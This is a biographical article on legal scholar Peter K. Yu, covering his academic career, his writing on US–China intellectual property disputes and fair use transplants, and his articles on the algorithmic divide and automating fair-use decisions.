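# Peter K. Yu: legal career, intellectual property scholarship and writing on AI

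## Education and academic posts

Peter K. Yu (余家明) is a legal scholar from Hong Kong who teaches at Texas A&M University's law school in Fort Worth, where he directs the Center for Law and Intellectual Property. He is best known for his work on international intellectual property law, especially his writing about China. Since about 2019 he has also written on artificial intelligence. He is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. According to its profile of him, *Peter K. Yu*, he has written or edited ten books and written more than 250 articles and book chapters.

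### Basic legal terms

Intellectual property means legal rights over creations such as books, inventions and brands, chiefly copyright, patents and trademarks. Unlike rights in land or goods, these rights do not depend on any physical thing, as South Texas College of Law Houston's *Intellectual Property Law* explains. A novelist who has sold every printed copy of a book can still own the copyright in it. Copyright covers original works of expression, including text, music, film and software. It gives the owner control over copying for a limited period and protects the way an author expressed an idea, not the idea itself.

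Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, weighing four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976:

1. the purpose and character of the use;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work.

No formula fixes how much each fair use factor counts, so lawyers can rarely promise a client that a use is fair. Midjourney, which makes image-generating software, wanted Disney to hand over documents about its own AI tools, arguing that a studio building such tools concedes that they produce something new. A court rejected this argument in June 2026 because the first factor concerns what the defendant did with the work. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, was not wholly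 convinced, since the two companies seem to have the same purpose and to differ only in who they are. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) reports that judges also disagree about the fourth factor, specifically whether a mass of competing machine-made works counts as market harm when no single one closely resembles the original.

Outside the United States, the main reference point is the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization treaty that sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection. Members may exceed these standards, and they can bring a WTO case against any member they think falls short. A good part of Yu's international work concerns how much freedom the treaty leaves poorer countries.

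### Cardozo and Michigan State, 1999 to 2007

Yu earned a BA in English and political science from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 1996 and a law degree (JD) from the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, part of Yeshiva University in New York, in 1999. He graduated as a member of the Order of the Coif, an honor society for law students near the top of their class.

Cardozo kept him on, at first as an administrator. According to his CV on bepress, a site that hosts academic work, he was deputy director of the school's Howard M. Squadron Program in Law, Media and Society from 1999 and executive director of its intellectual property program from 2000. He became an acting assistant professor in 2001. During those years he was also a research associate of a comparative media law program at Oxford. Communications law was therefore part of his work from the start, and it has remained so at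 every university where he has worked since.

Michigan State University College of Law hired Yu in 2003 and made him an associate professor a year later. He founded its Intellectual Property and Communications Law Program and directed it until 2007. In 2004 he added a master's program in the same two subjects, with an LL.M. for students who had a law degree and an M.J. for those who did not. Law360's *Michigan State To Offer LLM In IP Law* counted fewer than twenty such programs in the country.

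He also held appointments outside the law school, in the telecommunication department and the Asian Studies Center. In January 2007 he was a guest on the group blog Law and Technology Theory. *Introducing Peter Yu* (2007) listed these appointments and a research fellowship in Wuhan, China, and congratulated him on *Intellectual Property and Information Wealth*, a newly published four-volume collection. He was then less than eight years out of law school. In his last year at Michigan State he won two teaching awards, one from the university and one from the law students' association.

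The Michigan State University College of Law has continued to run the program since Yu left, under the slightly longer name *Intellectual Property, Information & Communications Law Program*. Its director is now Sean Pager, whose research deals with intellectual property and creative industries, according to the college's *Sean A. Pager*.

### Drake and Wuhan, 2007 to 2015

In 2007 Yu moved to Drake University in Des Moines, Iowa, as the first holder of its Kern Family Chair in Intellectual Property Law and founding director of its Intellectual Property Law Center. According to Drake University's *Drake Law School Names First Intellectual Property Law Prof*, Wayne Kern, a 1972 graduate of the law school who had gone into business, and his wife Donna, a retired physician, gave $1.5 million to endow the chair. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, a seed company that DuPont then owned, also committed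 $750,000 to help develop the wider program.

The school said it wanted a fuller intellectual property curriculum with an emphasis on biotechnology and the agricultural sciences, which suited both the second donor and the state of Iowa. It also wanted to reach lawyers and students abroad, partly through a summer institute planned for 2008. The dean, David Walker, said Yu had already built two nationally ranked programs, presumably those at Cardozo and Michigan State.

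The center opened in the fall of 2007 and soon held a roundtable for about 50 scholars from five countries. Yu had already co-founded the annual Intellectual Property Scholars Conference, which rotates among Cardozo, DePaul, Stanford and Berkeley. At the Drake roundtable, speakers presented unfinished work for the audience to criticize, labeling each paper by its stage, from "gathering ingredients" through "half-baked" to "ready to serve". Drake University's *Intellectual Property Scholars Roundtable draws legal academics from around the world* mentions papers on agricultural development and on regional food names such as "Iowa-80 Beef".

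The center gave more attention to China than to biotechnology. A few years later, Drake University's *Professor Peter Yu* described it as one of very few centers in the United States that specialized in Chinese intellectual property law, and did not mention biotechnology. The center had held a two-day conference on China in October 2009 and hosted visiting scholars from four Chinese cities. It could draw on an older exchange between Drake and a law university in Chongqing, but the change of emphasis also followed the interests of its director, Yu, who was editing a handbook on Chinese intellectual property law and had testified on the subject before the US International Trade Commission.

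By 2014 the center had ranked among the top 25 intellectual property programs in *U.S. News and World Report* for six consecutive years, according to Drake University's *Drake Law professor provides analysis of new copyright bill in Hong Kong* (2014). The rankings come from surveys of other law schools, so they measure standing among academics more than teaching. Still, the center had risen quickly for a new one at a small university. The university was announcing a talk Yu gave at Hong Kong's Legislative Council, at a member's invitation, on the strengths and weaknesses of a pending copyright bill. He had earlier sent the Hong Kong government a position paper, written with the help of three Drake students, which argued for more freedom to use copyrighted material in non-commercial works such as homemade YouTube videos. In 2013 he had also started a second master's program, in global intellectual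 property law, which he directed until he left.

Yu held two other positions alongside the Drake chair. One was a visiting chair, from 2008 to 2011, as Wenlan Scholar Chair Professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan, where he had been a research fellow since his time at Michigan State. He traveled to Wuhan regularly to lecture and give seminars, and was to build up exchanges between the Drake center and Zhongnan's Center for Studies of Intellectual Property Rights. Zhongnan had awarded the chair only twice since creating it, according to Drake University's *Prof. Yu honored with visiting chair professorship in China*.

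Yu was also general editor of *The WIPO Journal* from 2009 to 2016. Thomson Reuters launched the peer-reviewed journal with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The general editor read submissions first and decided which to send to members of the editorial board for review. The first board's members came from nine countries, including Argentina, India and South Africa. In the foreword to the first issue, WIPO (2009) promised a forum where experts could debate international questions from different perspectives, and named climate change, health care and food security as problems that now involved intellectual property law.

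Yu wrote the first article. He described a system strained from two sides, as developed countries were convinced that existing treaties protected too little and poorer countries were losing access to medicines and knowledge as protection grew. He denied that this was a crisis and asked both camps for more empirical research and less polarized argument. As an editor backed by a UN agency, Yu had reason to sound conciliatory, but the contributors were a varied group, including Frederick Abbott, who wrote about customs seizures of generic medicines, and Handong Wu, who wrote about a century of intellectual property law in China.

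### Texas A&M since 2015

Texas A&M's law school recruited Yu in 2015 as one of 12 new faculty, when most law schools were cutting back. Five of the 12 worked on intellectual property. Hispanic Outlook's *Texas A&M University School of Law Hires 12 New Faculty* (2015) reported the university's hope that these five, with two scholars already there, would make the program one of the best in the country. Notes by a colleague, Byrnes (2015), introduce Yu together with Srividhya Ragavan, who had worked with departments of the Indian government, and Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a patent specialist who had advised the chief economist of the US Patent and Trademark Office.

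At Texas A&M, Yu joined an existing center, the Center for Law and Intellectual Property, which was founded before the university acquired the law school from Texas Wesleyan University in 2013. The founding date is unclear because the university system's directory entry, Texas A&M University System's *Center for Law and Intellectual Property*, gives 2009 in its description but lists 1 January 2006 as the date of establishment. The center's mission is to promote the study and practice of intellectual property law, and in particular to serve as a research hub with partners abroad.

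Yu was co-director for two years and has been sole director since 2017. The job has included a trip to China, Japan, Singapore and Vietnam in November and December 2016 to discuss joint work with other intellectual property programs and tell students and professors about a new master's program in Fort Worth. He also lectured in Singapore on China's business culture, opened a conference in Ho Chi Minh City with a talk on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then awaiting ratification, and met staff of Médecins Sans Frontières in Hong Kong about access to medicines. In Texas A&M University School of Law's *Intellectual Property Prof. Led Law School Collaboration Talks Across Asia*, he said he hoped to learn what foreign law students needed from the new degrees.

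Most of the center's visible work is conferences. In March 2026 it held a two-day symposium on the 50th anniversary of the 1976 Copyright Act. The 26 speakers included one from the US Copyright Office and others from Canada and Germany. Yu was on the program, as were Michael Carroll and Michael Madison, who had advised younger colleagues at Drake's first roundtable. The event archive in Texas A&M University School of Law's *"50th Anniversary of the 1976 Copyright Act" Symposium* covers a wide range of subjects. In 2017 the center ran a workshop for local inventors with the US Patent and Trademark Office. In December 2021 it joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong for an event on patent litigation in China, including court orders that bar a company from pursuing the same dispute in another country.

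Two of Yu's older projects have also come to Texas. The Chinese Internet Research Conference, which he co-founded in 2003, held its fifteenth meeting at the center in June 2017. Texas A&M also hosts an annual roundtable for intellectual property scholars, like the one at Drake, and held the ninth in November 2025. Ioanna Tourkochoriti of the University of Baltimore thanks Yu and the roundtable's participants for their comments. She had earlier taken part in a 2024 panel at the law school on AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and China.

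Since 2017 Yu has held a joint appointment as professor of communication, again combining law and communication as he had at Michigan State. In 2020 he became the first law school faculty member named a Regents Professor, the highest honor that the Texas A&M University System gives to faculty, according to the American Law Institute's *Peter Yu Named Texas A&M Regents Professor*. The award dates from 1996 and recognizes teaching, research and service with an effect beyond the recipient's own institution. He became a University Distinguished Professor in 2024. Two law colleagues had already received that title, Glynn Lunney in 2020 and Huyen Pham in 2023, according to Texas A&M University's *2025 University Distinguished Professors*.

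He has published faster since moving to Texas. Drake credited him with more than 40 articles and chapters when its center was new and more than 100 by 2014. His current biography gives a total of 250 or more. These round figures suggest that he has published over half of his work, including [all of his work on AI](#), since about the time of the move.

Yu has not changed universities since. As of late June 2026, Leiter Reports' *Lateral hires in law with tenure or on tenure-track, 2025-26* (2026), a running list of American law professors switching schools, included one scholar leaving Texas A&M and another arriving, but not Yu. In mid-September, the Texas A&M University School of Law's faculty directory still listed him as director of the center, with both professorial titles.

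## Writing on China and international intellectual property

In the 1990s the US government repeatedly threatened China with tariffs over the copying of American music, films and software. Each time, China promised to do better, but the copying continued. Yu became known for asking why the threats had so little lasting effect. He argued that a country reliably protects foreign creations only when people in that country also want them protected.

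### Trade threats and the twelve-step plan

In *From Pirates to Partners* (2000), Yu describes three rounds of US trade threats against China over intellectual property. The United States mainly relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president investigate unfair trade practices and impose sanctions. Under Special 301, added in 1988, the US Trade Representative names countries that protect intellectual property poorly and must open an investigation of any country in the worst category within thirty days. The United States can impose tariffs if talks fail, usually within six months.

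China entered that category in April 1991. The United States threatened tariffs on $1.5 billion of textiles, shoes, electronics and medicines, and China responded with its own list of goods of similar value, including aircraft, cotton and steel. The two countries signed an agreement in January 1992, hours before the deadline. They reached another last-minute deal in February 1995 and a third in June 1996. Before the third deal, the United States had threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of goods, and China had announced countermeasures within thirty minutes.

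Yu thought the cycle had become predictable. After the threats and the late agreement, enforcement would improve for a few months and then slip once attention moved elsewhere, and American companies would start complaining again. Others saw this pattern too. Oksenberg, Potter and a third author proposed a cooperative approach in an issue of *NBR Analysis*. According to the issue's introduction, the yearly confrontations put at risk even American companies that had no serious intellectual property problem in China.

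The threats led to a 1992 agreement under which China lengthened patents from fifteen to twenty years, allowed patents on medicines, protected software and joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Yu called this agreement very successful in creating a legal system on paper. Enforcement was the problem, and repeated threats became less effective at improving it because Washington never carried them out and China learned that it could take its business elsewhere. During the 1996 dispute, Premier Li Peng went to France and ordered thirty Airbus planes for $1.5 billion, although a press report that Yu cites attributed the choice mainly to business reasons. The 1996 accord mostly repeated earlier promises and gave American officials no right to check that pirate factories had closed.

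Yu also thought the threats did not address the causes of piracy, which he listed as Confucian beliefs, the socialist economy, distrust of Western institutions, nationalism, censorship and a very different legal culture. He believed foreign bullying fed the nationalism and alienated Chinese people who supported stronger protection. The list is long enough to explain almost any outcome, and the Confucian part fits poorly with his later work, which explains the same behavior mainly by economic interest.

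His alternative started from the 1997 summit at which presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a "constructive strategic partnership". Many commentators thought the phrase was symbolic, and Yu conceded that the summit statement left room for more sanctions. He still based a twelve-step plan on the partnership, and its first step was to abandon coercion. The first three steps aimed at steadier relations and better American knowledge of China, and the next three at persuading China's leaders. The other six were long-term efforts to build a system that could survive without foreign pressure. He wanted all twelve to proceed at once.

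Yu's evidence was more mixed than his conclusion. He quoted a 2000 US government report that China had virtually shut down the production and export of pirated discs and was now importing them, a better result than his cycle would predict. He also cited Alan Sykes, a scholar of trade law, who judged Section 301 fairly successful at making governments change their practices. Yu replied that such gains do not last, citing newspaper figures that put American losses from Chinese piracy at about $1 billion in 1995 and $2 billion in 1998.

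### The WTO and the Trade Commission

After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, Yu returned to the subject in a 2006 sequel. He argued that the United States could no longer impose sanctions on its own and would have to bring any complaint to the WTO, which he also advised against. He thought many of China's recent amendments came from the needs of its growing market economy and not simply from WTO requirements, so domestic support for protection was already forming.

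The sequel was also more practical. Yu described five cases in which foreign owners had protected their assets without relying on intellectual property law, then examined three well-known disputes over unauthorized Harry Potter books, Pfizer's Viagra patent and the trademarks of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Chinese authorities had increased their efforts to protect the Olympic marks. This suggests they could enforce the law when they had an interest in doing so, though it is weak evidence of how they would treat a foreign film studio.

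Justin Hughes, a professor at Cardozo, considered the same possible case in *IP Enforcement In China, a potential WTO case, and U.S.-China Relations* (2006), a statement to a US commission on relations with China. He distinguished a narrow complaint from a broader one that would compare Chinese enforcement with an outside standard, and warned about the burden of proof. He did not rule out a case, but wanted any case to be carefully timed and fully transparent to Beijing.

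The United States did file a complaint, and the panel ruled in 2009. According to Yu's *The U.S.-China Forced Technology Transfer Dispute* (2022), China won on its high thresholds for criminal prosecution, the United States won on China's denial of copyright to works China had not authorized for publication, and the two split a claim about how customs officers disposed of fake goods. Neither side appealed. Yu was in Geneva that February to explain the ruling to diplomats, according to Drake University's *Drake Law professor shares expertise on China*. The result gave his warning some support, since the United States lost the claim about criminal thresholds, which probably mattered most for everyday piracy.

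In June 2010, while he held the Drake chair, Yu testified before the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade questions for Congress. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to know what Chinese infringement and "indigenous innovation" policies, which favor technology developed in China, cost the American economy. Drake University lists four difficulties that he raised:

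1. how to put a value on intangibles such as free speech, a free press and democratic transition;
2. what to count as part of the American economy when business is global and changes quickly;
3. how to tell good indigenous innovation policies from bad ones;
4. how intellectual property protection affects a country's competitive position.

The fourth is the most interesting, because Yu thought American success could be partly self-defeating. Stronger protection in China would help American owners of patents and copyrights, but it would also make China a better place to do research and so reduce America's appeal to research companies, scientists and engineers.

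After the hearing he called much of the data that industries supplied or the press reported "problematic and highly incredible". He wanted more empirical work before anyone changed policy. The criticism was fair, but it also applies to the newspaper figures in his own 2000 article.

### When a copying country starts to protect

By this time Yu was asking when China would reach a "crossover", the point at which stronger protection serves its interest. *The Rise and Decline of the Intellectual Property Powers* begins with China's reputation as the "poster child" of piracy and treats piracy as a stage that a country can move past. A country with few inventions, books or brands of its own gains by copying other people's. Once its companies have more to lose from copying, they press their government for protection.

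The United States is a good precedent. For its first century it gave foreign authors no copyright, and its publishers freely reprinted British books. Congress changed the rule in 1891, after American authors and some publishers campaigned for the change. The country stayed outside the Berne Convention until 1988, and by then it was pressing other governments to raise their standards.

China has moved in the direction Yu expected. He was already discussing its emergence as a patent powerhouse in a talk in Tel Aviv in November 2012, according to Drake University's *Drake law professor to headline annual intellectual property seminar in Israel*. Chinese applicants passed Americans in international patent applications in 2019, although these counts are a rough guide because subsidies have encouraged some filings of little value. China also set up special intellectual property courts in Beijing,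 Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014. Caixin Global's *Forced Technology Transfers Are Becoming a Moot Issue* (2019), which reached much the same view as Yu, credited these courts with a vast improvement and expected more as China created more intellectual property of its own.

However, Longo (2019) reports that one in three North American corporations said Chinese companies had stolen their intellectual property in the past decade, and one in five said this had happened in the past year. These are allegations, but they date from when China was already a leading source of patents. The crossover argument is consistent with them if protection improves first in industries where Chinese companies lead, but then a foreign company in another industry can tell little from the argument about how long it must wait for better protection.

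### Forced technology transfer

The US government's case for tariffs is the strongest objection to Yu's view of China. The Trump administration opened a new Section 301 investigation in August 2017, and the Trade Representative published the findings in March 2018. *Two Decades of TRIPS in China* (Yu, 2023) lists forced technology transfer, discriminatory licensing rules and computer hacking among the findings. Forced technology transfer has no settled definition, but it usually means that a foreign company must share its know-how before it may do business in the country. In the trade war that followed, the two countries imposed tariffs on close to $750 billion of goods. Yu had expected in 2006 that WTO membership would end unilateral sanctions, but it did not.

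Ordinary piracy might fade as a country grows richer, but the Trade Representative described a more deliberate state program to acquire foreign technology, and alleged that the Chinese government had conducted or supported intrusions into American companies' networks for over a decade. If that is right, waiting for the crossover may mean that foreign companies lose their lead before China has innovators of its own. In *China's Forced Technology Transfer Problem*, the economist Branstetter (2018) considered no part of the trade confrontation more crucial than this issue, and called the Chinese rules in effect a tax on the foreign company and a subsidy to a less innovative Chinese one.

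It is harder to say how often this happened. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) cites a 2015 US–China Business Council survey in which 59 percent of firms worried about transferring technology to China, but only 23 percent had been asked to do so in the previous three years. These requests were not always orders, since a firm may agree to share technology to secure a Chinese partner. But companies also had reason to keep quiet about pressure from officials whose approval they needed.

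Yu answered in 2022 by examining the complaint the United States had filed at the WTO the day after publishing its findings. The complaint challenged two sets of Chinese regulations. The first made a foreign supplier liable if a Chinese company infringed someone else's rights by using the supplier's technology. It also gave ownership of any improvement to whoever made it, so a Chinese licensee could patent an improvement and keep the American supplier from using it. The second let a joint venture keep using licensed technology after the contract ended. The United States argued that these rules broke two parts of the TRIPS Agreement, the duty to treat foreigners no worse than nationals and the right of patent owners to license their patents.

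Yu thought the first argument was stronger, because the rules on suppliers applied only to technology that crossed the border and so discriminated on their face. He found the rest of the complaint weak. The TRIPS Agreement does not mention improvements, and it lets members act against license terms that restrain competition, including some that give improvements back to the supplier. WTO rules give no company a right to enter a foreign market and forbid joint venture requirements only in certain areas. The regulations had also been in force for nearly two decades, so American companies knew about them and could have set their prices accordingly.

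He suspected that American companies were lucky the panel never ruled, since a defeat would have helped poorer countries demand more technology from richer ones. He also placed the dispute in the history of such demands. After the Second World War, newly independent countries doubted that the treaties their colonial rulers had signed for them suited their needs. Some considered leaving the Berne Convention for a looser copyright treaty. In 1967, Berne members meeting in Stockholm offered them a protocol with easier terms on translation, reproduction, broadcasting and the length of copyright. Senegal, Pakistan and Romania ratified it in full, but Britain, West Germany, Canada and other richer countries rejected it. Against that background, China's demand for technology in return for market access looks less unusual. Brazil, Japan and South Korea once had similar policies.

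This is a good answer to the charge that China broke the treaty but a weaker one to the economic charge, because a policy can be lawful and common and still cost foreign companies a great deal. The regulations in the complaint also did not concern hacking. Yu cites two trade scholars, Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir, who suggested that China may have violated the spirit of WTO rules without violating the letter, and noted that a WTO panel can enforce only the letter.

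China changed the disputed rules before a panel could decide the case. In March 2019 it passed a law barring officials from forcing technology transfer by administrative means, and a few days later it deleted the provisions that the United States had challenged. The United States suspended its case that June, and in January 2020 the two countries signed a trade agreement with more than forty provisions on intellectual property or technology transfer. The panel's authority lapsed in June 2021.

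The timing suggests that pressure worked, and faster than Yu's early article would lead one to expect. But China also rewrote its statutes under pressure in 1992, and the dispute then moved to enforcement, which could happen again. According to the American government, Chinese officials often made their demands orally and behind closed doors, and the new law leaves them other means of pressure, such as security reviews of foreign investments.

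### Countries that borrow fair use

Yu has also studied countries that choose to adopt an American rule. Lawyers call a rule that one country copies or adapts from another a legal transplant, and Yu had already used the idea in writing about China. His survey of half a century of scholarship on Chinese intellectual property (Yu, 2018) called one period "imitation and transplantation" and the next "standardization and customization". He applied the idea of legal transplants to fair use in two further articles, from 2018 and 2019.

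Yu summarizes his 2018 and 2019 articles on fair use in *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* (2020). The 2019 article documents a growing worldwide trend toward the American model and, more cautiously, a slow shift in international copyright norms. In the 2018 article, he counted eight ways countries had brought fair use into their own law, which suggests that few of them were simply choosing between copying the American statute and rejecting it.

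The usual alternative to fair use is fair dealing, which allows copying without permission only for purposes listed in the statute. A judge applying fair use to a homemade video parody of a pop song can go straight to the four factors. Under fair dealing, the judge must first check whether parody is a listed purpose, and if it is not, the defense fails however harmless the video may be. Yu describes fair dealing as closed-ended and fair use as open-ended and flexible, and notes that some places have mixed the two.

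Choosing between fair dealing and fair use proved hard in Hong Kong, whose copyright law follows the British model and uses fair dealing. Yu had argued there for more freedom to make non-commercial works, and opposition legislators wanted the government's 2014 copyright bill to include an open-ended fair use rule. The government refused, and the bill failed in 2016. In December 2022, Hong Kong passed a law without that rule but added parody, satire, quotation and commentary on current events to the list of permitted uses. These additions cover much of what critics had wanted to protect.

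Hong Kong had some reason to be cautious. American judges have decades of decisions to guide them when they weigh the four fair use factors, and a country that copies only the statute starts with no such decisions of its own. Users can also see more clearly what they may do from a list of permitted uses. But legislators must foresee each new kind of use or amend the law later, which in Hong Kong took eight years from the 2014 bill.

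## First articles on AI: unequal access and automated fair use

Yu's first articles on AI grew out of his earlier work on the internet. In 2002, while teaching at Cardozo, he wrote about the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access. In 2006 he wrote about digital locks, the software that stops a buyer from copying a song or film. He returned to both subjects in 2020 in articles about algorithms. An algorithm is a series of steps for a computer to follow. In machine learning, the kind of AI that mainly concerned him, the computer works out many of the steps itself from examples.

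A slightly earlier article, published in the *Tulane Law Review* in 2019, discussed machine-generated data and a proposed right for those who produce it. It dealt more with the data AI uses than with AI itself. Yu (2020), in *The Algorithmic Divide and Equality in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on it to make the point that analyzing very large data sets may require companies to share more of their data.

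### The algorithmic divide

Yu uses the term "algorithmic divide" for the gap between people and countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. Scholars had written much more about biased algorithms than about people whom the technology did not reach at all. Yu described the gap using a five-part framework from his 2002 article: awareness, access, affordability, availability and adaptability.

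A farmer who could use a forecast of crop prices must meet all five conditions. She has to know that such forecasts exist, have an internet connection, and be able to pay for the service. Someone must also have built a forecast that covers her crop and her local market, which is less likely if the developers all live in rich countries. She also has to be able to use what she learns, for example by selling a month later. Awareness has changed the most since 2002. People without the internet in the late 1990s usually knew what they lacked, but people today can easily miss how an algorithm affects their lives.

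The article's figures are now out of date. In 2019, more than 90 percent of people in Japan, the United States and Britain were online, compared with about 5 percent in Burundi and the Central African Republic and 1.3 percent in Eritrea. Yu also cited a simulation by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications. In that simulation, the countries most ready for AI were about 11 percentage points ahead of slow adopters in using it by 2023, and about 23 points ahead by 2030.

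None of these numbers measured how many people used AI, and all of them predate the free chatbots through which many people now first use it directly. Free chatbots remove much of the price barrier for people who already have a phone and an internet connection, but they don't help people who have neither. Free versions are also usually weaker than paid ones, which fits Yu's point that affordability determines both whether people can use AI and the quality of what they get.

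Yu divides the resulting harm into deprivation, discrimination and distortion. Deprivation means missing out on the benefits of AI. He gives examples from developing countries, which he expected other researchers to neglect. In Rwanda, drones carry blood and medicine to clinics that are hard to reach by car. Researchers have used satellite images of lights at night to map poverty in African countries with incomplete economic data. He also reports that drones and machine learning helped plan the rebuilding of Sankhu, a town in Nepal hit by the 2015 earthquake, but this example is weaker because its source is an executive of a company that did the work.

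Missing out on AI harms people only if AI does them more good than damage. Chinmayi Arun, whom Yu quotes, warned about technology designed without regard to local conditions, citing the failure of "one laptop per child" and the use of Facebook to stir up violence in Myanmar. Yu answered that people are better off on balance with these tools, and that early users get to shape them. He added that richer people will use AI anyway and that poorer people will lose jobs as a result.

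Yu's argument about jobs is his strongest because it holds even for someone who distrusts AI, but job loss is also the problem that access to AI helps least. He quotes the investor Lee Kai-fu's prediction that robot factories will destroy developing countries' advantage in cheap labor. A worker who loses a job that way gains little from having a chatbot. Yu proposes large-scale retraining, which is a much bigger undertaking than providing access.

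Yu's discussion of discrimination covers bias that other scholars had already documented. In 2015 Google apologized after its photo software labeled two Black users as gorillas. Yu explains that such faults can grow when a system learns from its own output, including its mistakes. Not all of his examples fit the theme. Ben Bernanke failed to refinance his mortgage soon after stepping down as chair of the Federal Reserve because an automated system counted his recent job change against him, but he was hardly disadvantaged.

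Distortion affects everyone, including people with good access, because an analysis that leaves out much of the population gives the wrong answer. Boston's Street Bump app, which Yu discusses later in the article, shows how this can happen. From 2013 it used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to report potholes, and it reported more of them in wealthy neighborhoods, where more people had smartphones. A city that planned repairs from those reports alone would have underestimated the number of potholes in poorer neighborhoods.

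Yu proposes seven groups of remedies:

1. literacy, meaning public education about what algorithms do, and retraining for workers;
2. amelioration, including public programs to spread the technology, laws against discrimination, and more varied designers and data;
3. ethics, through professional codes, national laws and international standards;
4. transparency about data and results as well as computer code;
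5. accountability, through outside audits and a duty to correct faults quickly after a complaint;
6. competition between developers;
7. perspective, meaning realistic goals.

Most of this list deals with discrimination. For people who have no AI at all, Yu relies mainly on education and on subsidies like those governments have used for telephones and the internet, such as the American E-rate program for schools and libraries. His auditing proposals are more detailed. A company that wants to protect its code or its customers' privacy could give auditors an anonymous sample of its results. Yu would also change two US statutes, on computer fraud and digital locks, that can put outside testers at legal risk.

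Yu argues that competition between AI systems makes faults easier to find, especially when nobody can fully explain how any one system works. It also lets users choose between qualities such as speed and accuracy. But AI benefits from very large data sets, and with more competitors, each may hold less data. Yu therefore proposes making data easier to share and to move between companies, as he had in the Tulane article. His proposal does not address computing power, although a 2018 white paper he quotes listed it, along with data and skills, among the reasons a few countries and companies dominate AI.

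The last of Yu's seven remedies is to expect less of the other six. Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky, who had studied the Boston app, thought its critics were actually objecting to inequality in Boston, and asked whether a city should hold back a useful tool because it helps only some residents. Yu concluded that the aim should be to widen access to AI, since closing the divide completely is probably impossible. He also conceded that the word "divide" is misleading, because people fall along a range and one person can be well placed in some respects and badly placed in others.

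In *Algorithmic Inclusion*, a response in the same law review's forum, Haber (2021) took inclusion as the goal and raised further cautions about how to pursue it. Yu had written of an "ever-widening" divide, but Haber was uncertain whether AI would widen the existing digital divide. Yu's evidence does not settle this, because the growing gap in his figures came from a simulation. Yu has since returned to the subject, co-editing a book on inclusive innovation with Daryl Lim.

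### From digital locks to automated fair use

Digital locks can be crude. Pressing the shift key while loading a CD disabled SunnComm's copy protection, and the company threatened to sue the graduate student who discovered this. Digital locks can also block lawful copying by teachers and critics. In 2006, Yu proposed programming the locks to allow clearly lawful copying and leaving other cases to the courts. He expected the courts to decide a smaller share of cases as software improved.

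He revived this plan in two articles in 2020. *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* argues for having software decide, or help decide, whether a use of a copyrighted work is fair. *Artificial Intelligence, the Law–Machine Interface, and Fair Use Automation* then treats fair use as a test case for automating other flexible legal standards.

Copyright enforcement was already largely automatic. YouTube's Content ID system makes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded video and compares it with files supplied by copyright owners. It can detect a match but cannot tell a parody from a plain copy. By 2016 users were uploading 400 hours of video every minute, far too much for people to check. Yu argued that if software enforces copyright without allowing for fair use, the law shifts in owners' favor, and cautious users abandon projects that would have been lawful.

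Yu considered three objections, one of which was that the technology was not good enough. In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that fair use would require a "judge on a chip", and doubted that anyone would ever build one. Judges look at a use after it has happened, while programmers have to anticipate it. Yu replied that software could handle a useful part of fair use long before it could handle all of it.

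Legal scholars Dan Burk and Julie Cohen had already warned that software that approves only easy cases could narrow fair use. American guidelines from 1976 had that effect. They described a safe minimum of copying for teachers, but copyright owners, users and even courts came to treat that minimum as the limit. Yu quotes the warning, but his reply about gradual progress does not answer it.

Burk developed a broader objection in 2019, arguing that people would get used to the software's biases, "progressively altering the fair use standard it attempts to embody." There was already some evidence that software changes what people make. Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film for YouTube with a partner, described how they adjusted their editing by trial and error until their work passed Content ID.

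Yu accepted that creators would adapt to automated decisions but thought people adapt to any decision-maker. He thought the important question was whether machines would make worse decisions than people, or make bad ones more often. He also expected cautious creators to benefit from a quick, cheap answer, since many cannot afford a lawyer. But he noted that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether automation would help creators more than it hurt them.

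This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a stable standard for judging the machine's decisions, and Burk worried that the standard itself would change. If critics stop using long clips because software rejects them, fewer disputes about long clips will reach a judge, and short clips will start to look like the rule.

The remaining objection was that existing systems were full of errors and bias. The news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Yu noted that an automated fair use system trained on parodies would probably reach different decisions from one trained on textbooks. He thought such faults called for audits, corrections and human review, but did not justify abandoning automation.

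To show how far AI had come, however, Yu quoted Niva Elkin-Koren, a legal scholar who favors building fair use into software. Her examples included courts that use algorithms to score an offender's risk of reoffending, which is what COMPAS does. The courts' use of such software is poor evidence that it works well.

### Three ways to judge a film clip

Suppose a critic uploads a ten-minute video essay about suspense that includes forty seconds of a two-hour thriller, and Content ID finds the match. Yu describes three pathways by which software could decide whether the clip is fair use: translation, approximation and self-determination.

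In translation, programmers turn the law into code, and the system applies the four fair use factors. It can easily measure how much the critic took, which is just over half of one percent of the film. It is harder to tell how important those forty seconds are, since they might give away the ending. Yu suggests that viewing records could help, because Netflix tracks which scenes people pause or replay. Purpose is even harder to determine. Elkin-Koren proposed clues such as an educational web address or the presence of advertising, but advertising doesn't rule out criticism.

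Programmers may also interpret the same law differently. Lisa Shay and colleagues asked three teams to turn part of New York's traffic law into code and apply it to real driving data. The number of violations the programs found varied widely, depending on whether a team followed the letter of the law, its intent or extra instructions. Fair use is much less precise than traffic law, so it would probably be even harder to translate into code consistently. Yu proposes regular audits of the code.

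A system that uses approximation only has to reach the same results as people, without applying the four factors. It might learn from past decisions that clips with narration over them usually count as fair, and so approve the essay. Yu suggests that society might be satisfied if, for example, 90 percent of the results matched human decisions. On a site the size of YouTube, the other 10 percent would be many videos. The system might also rely on facts that should not affect the decision, such as the critic's race or religion.

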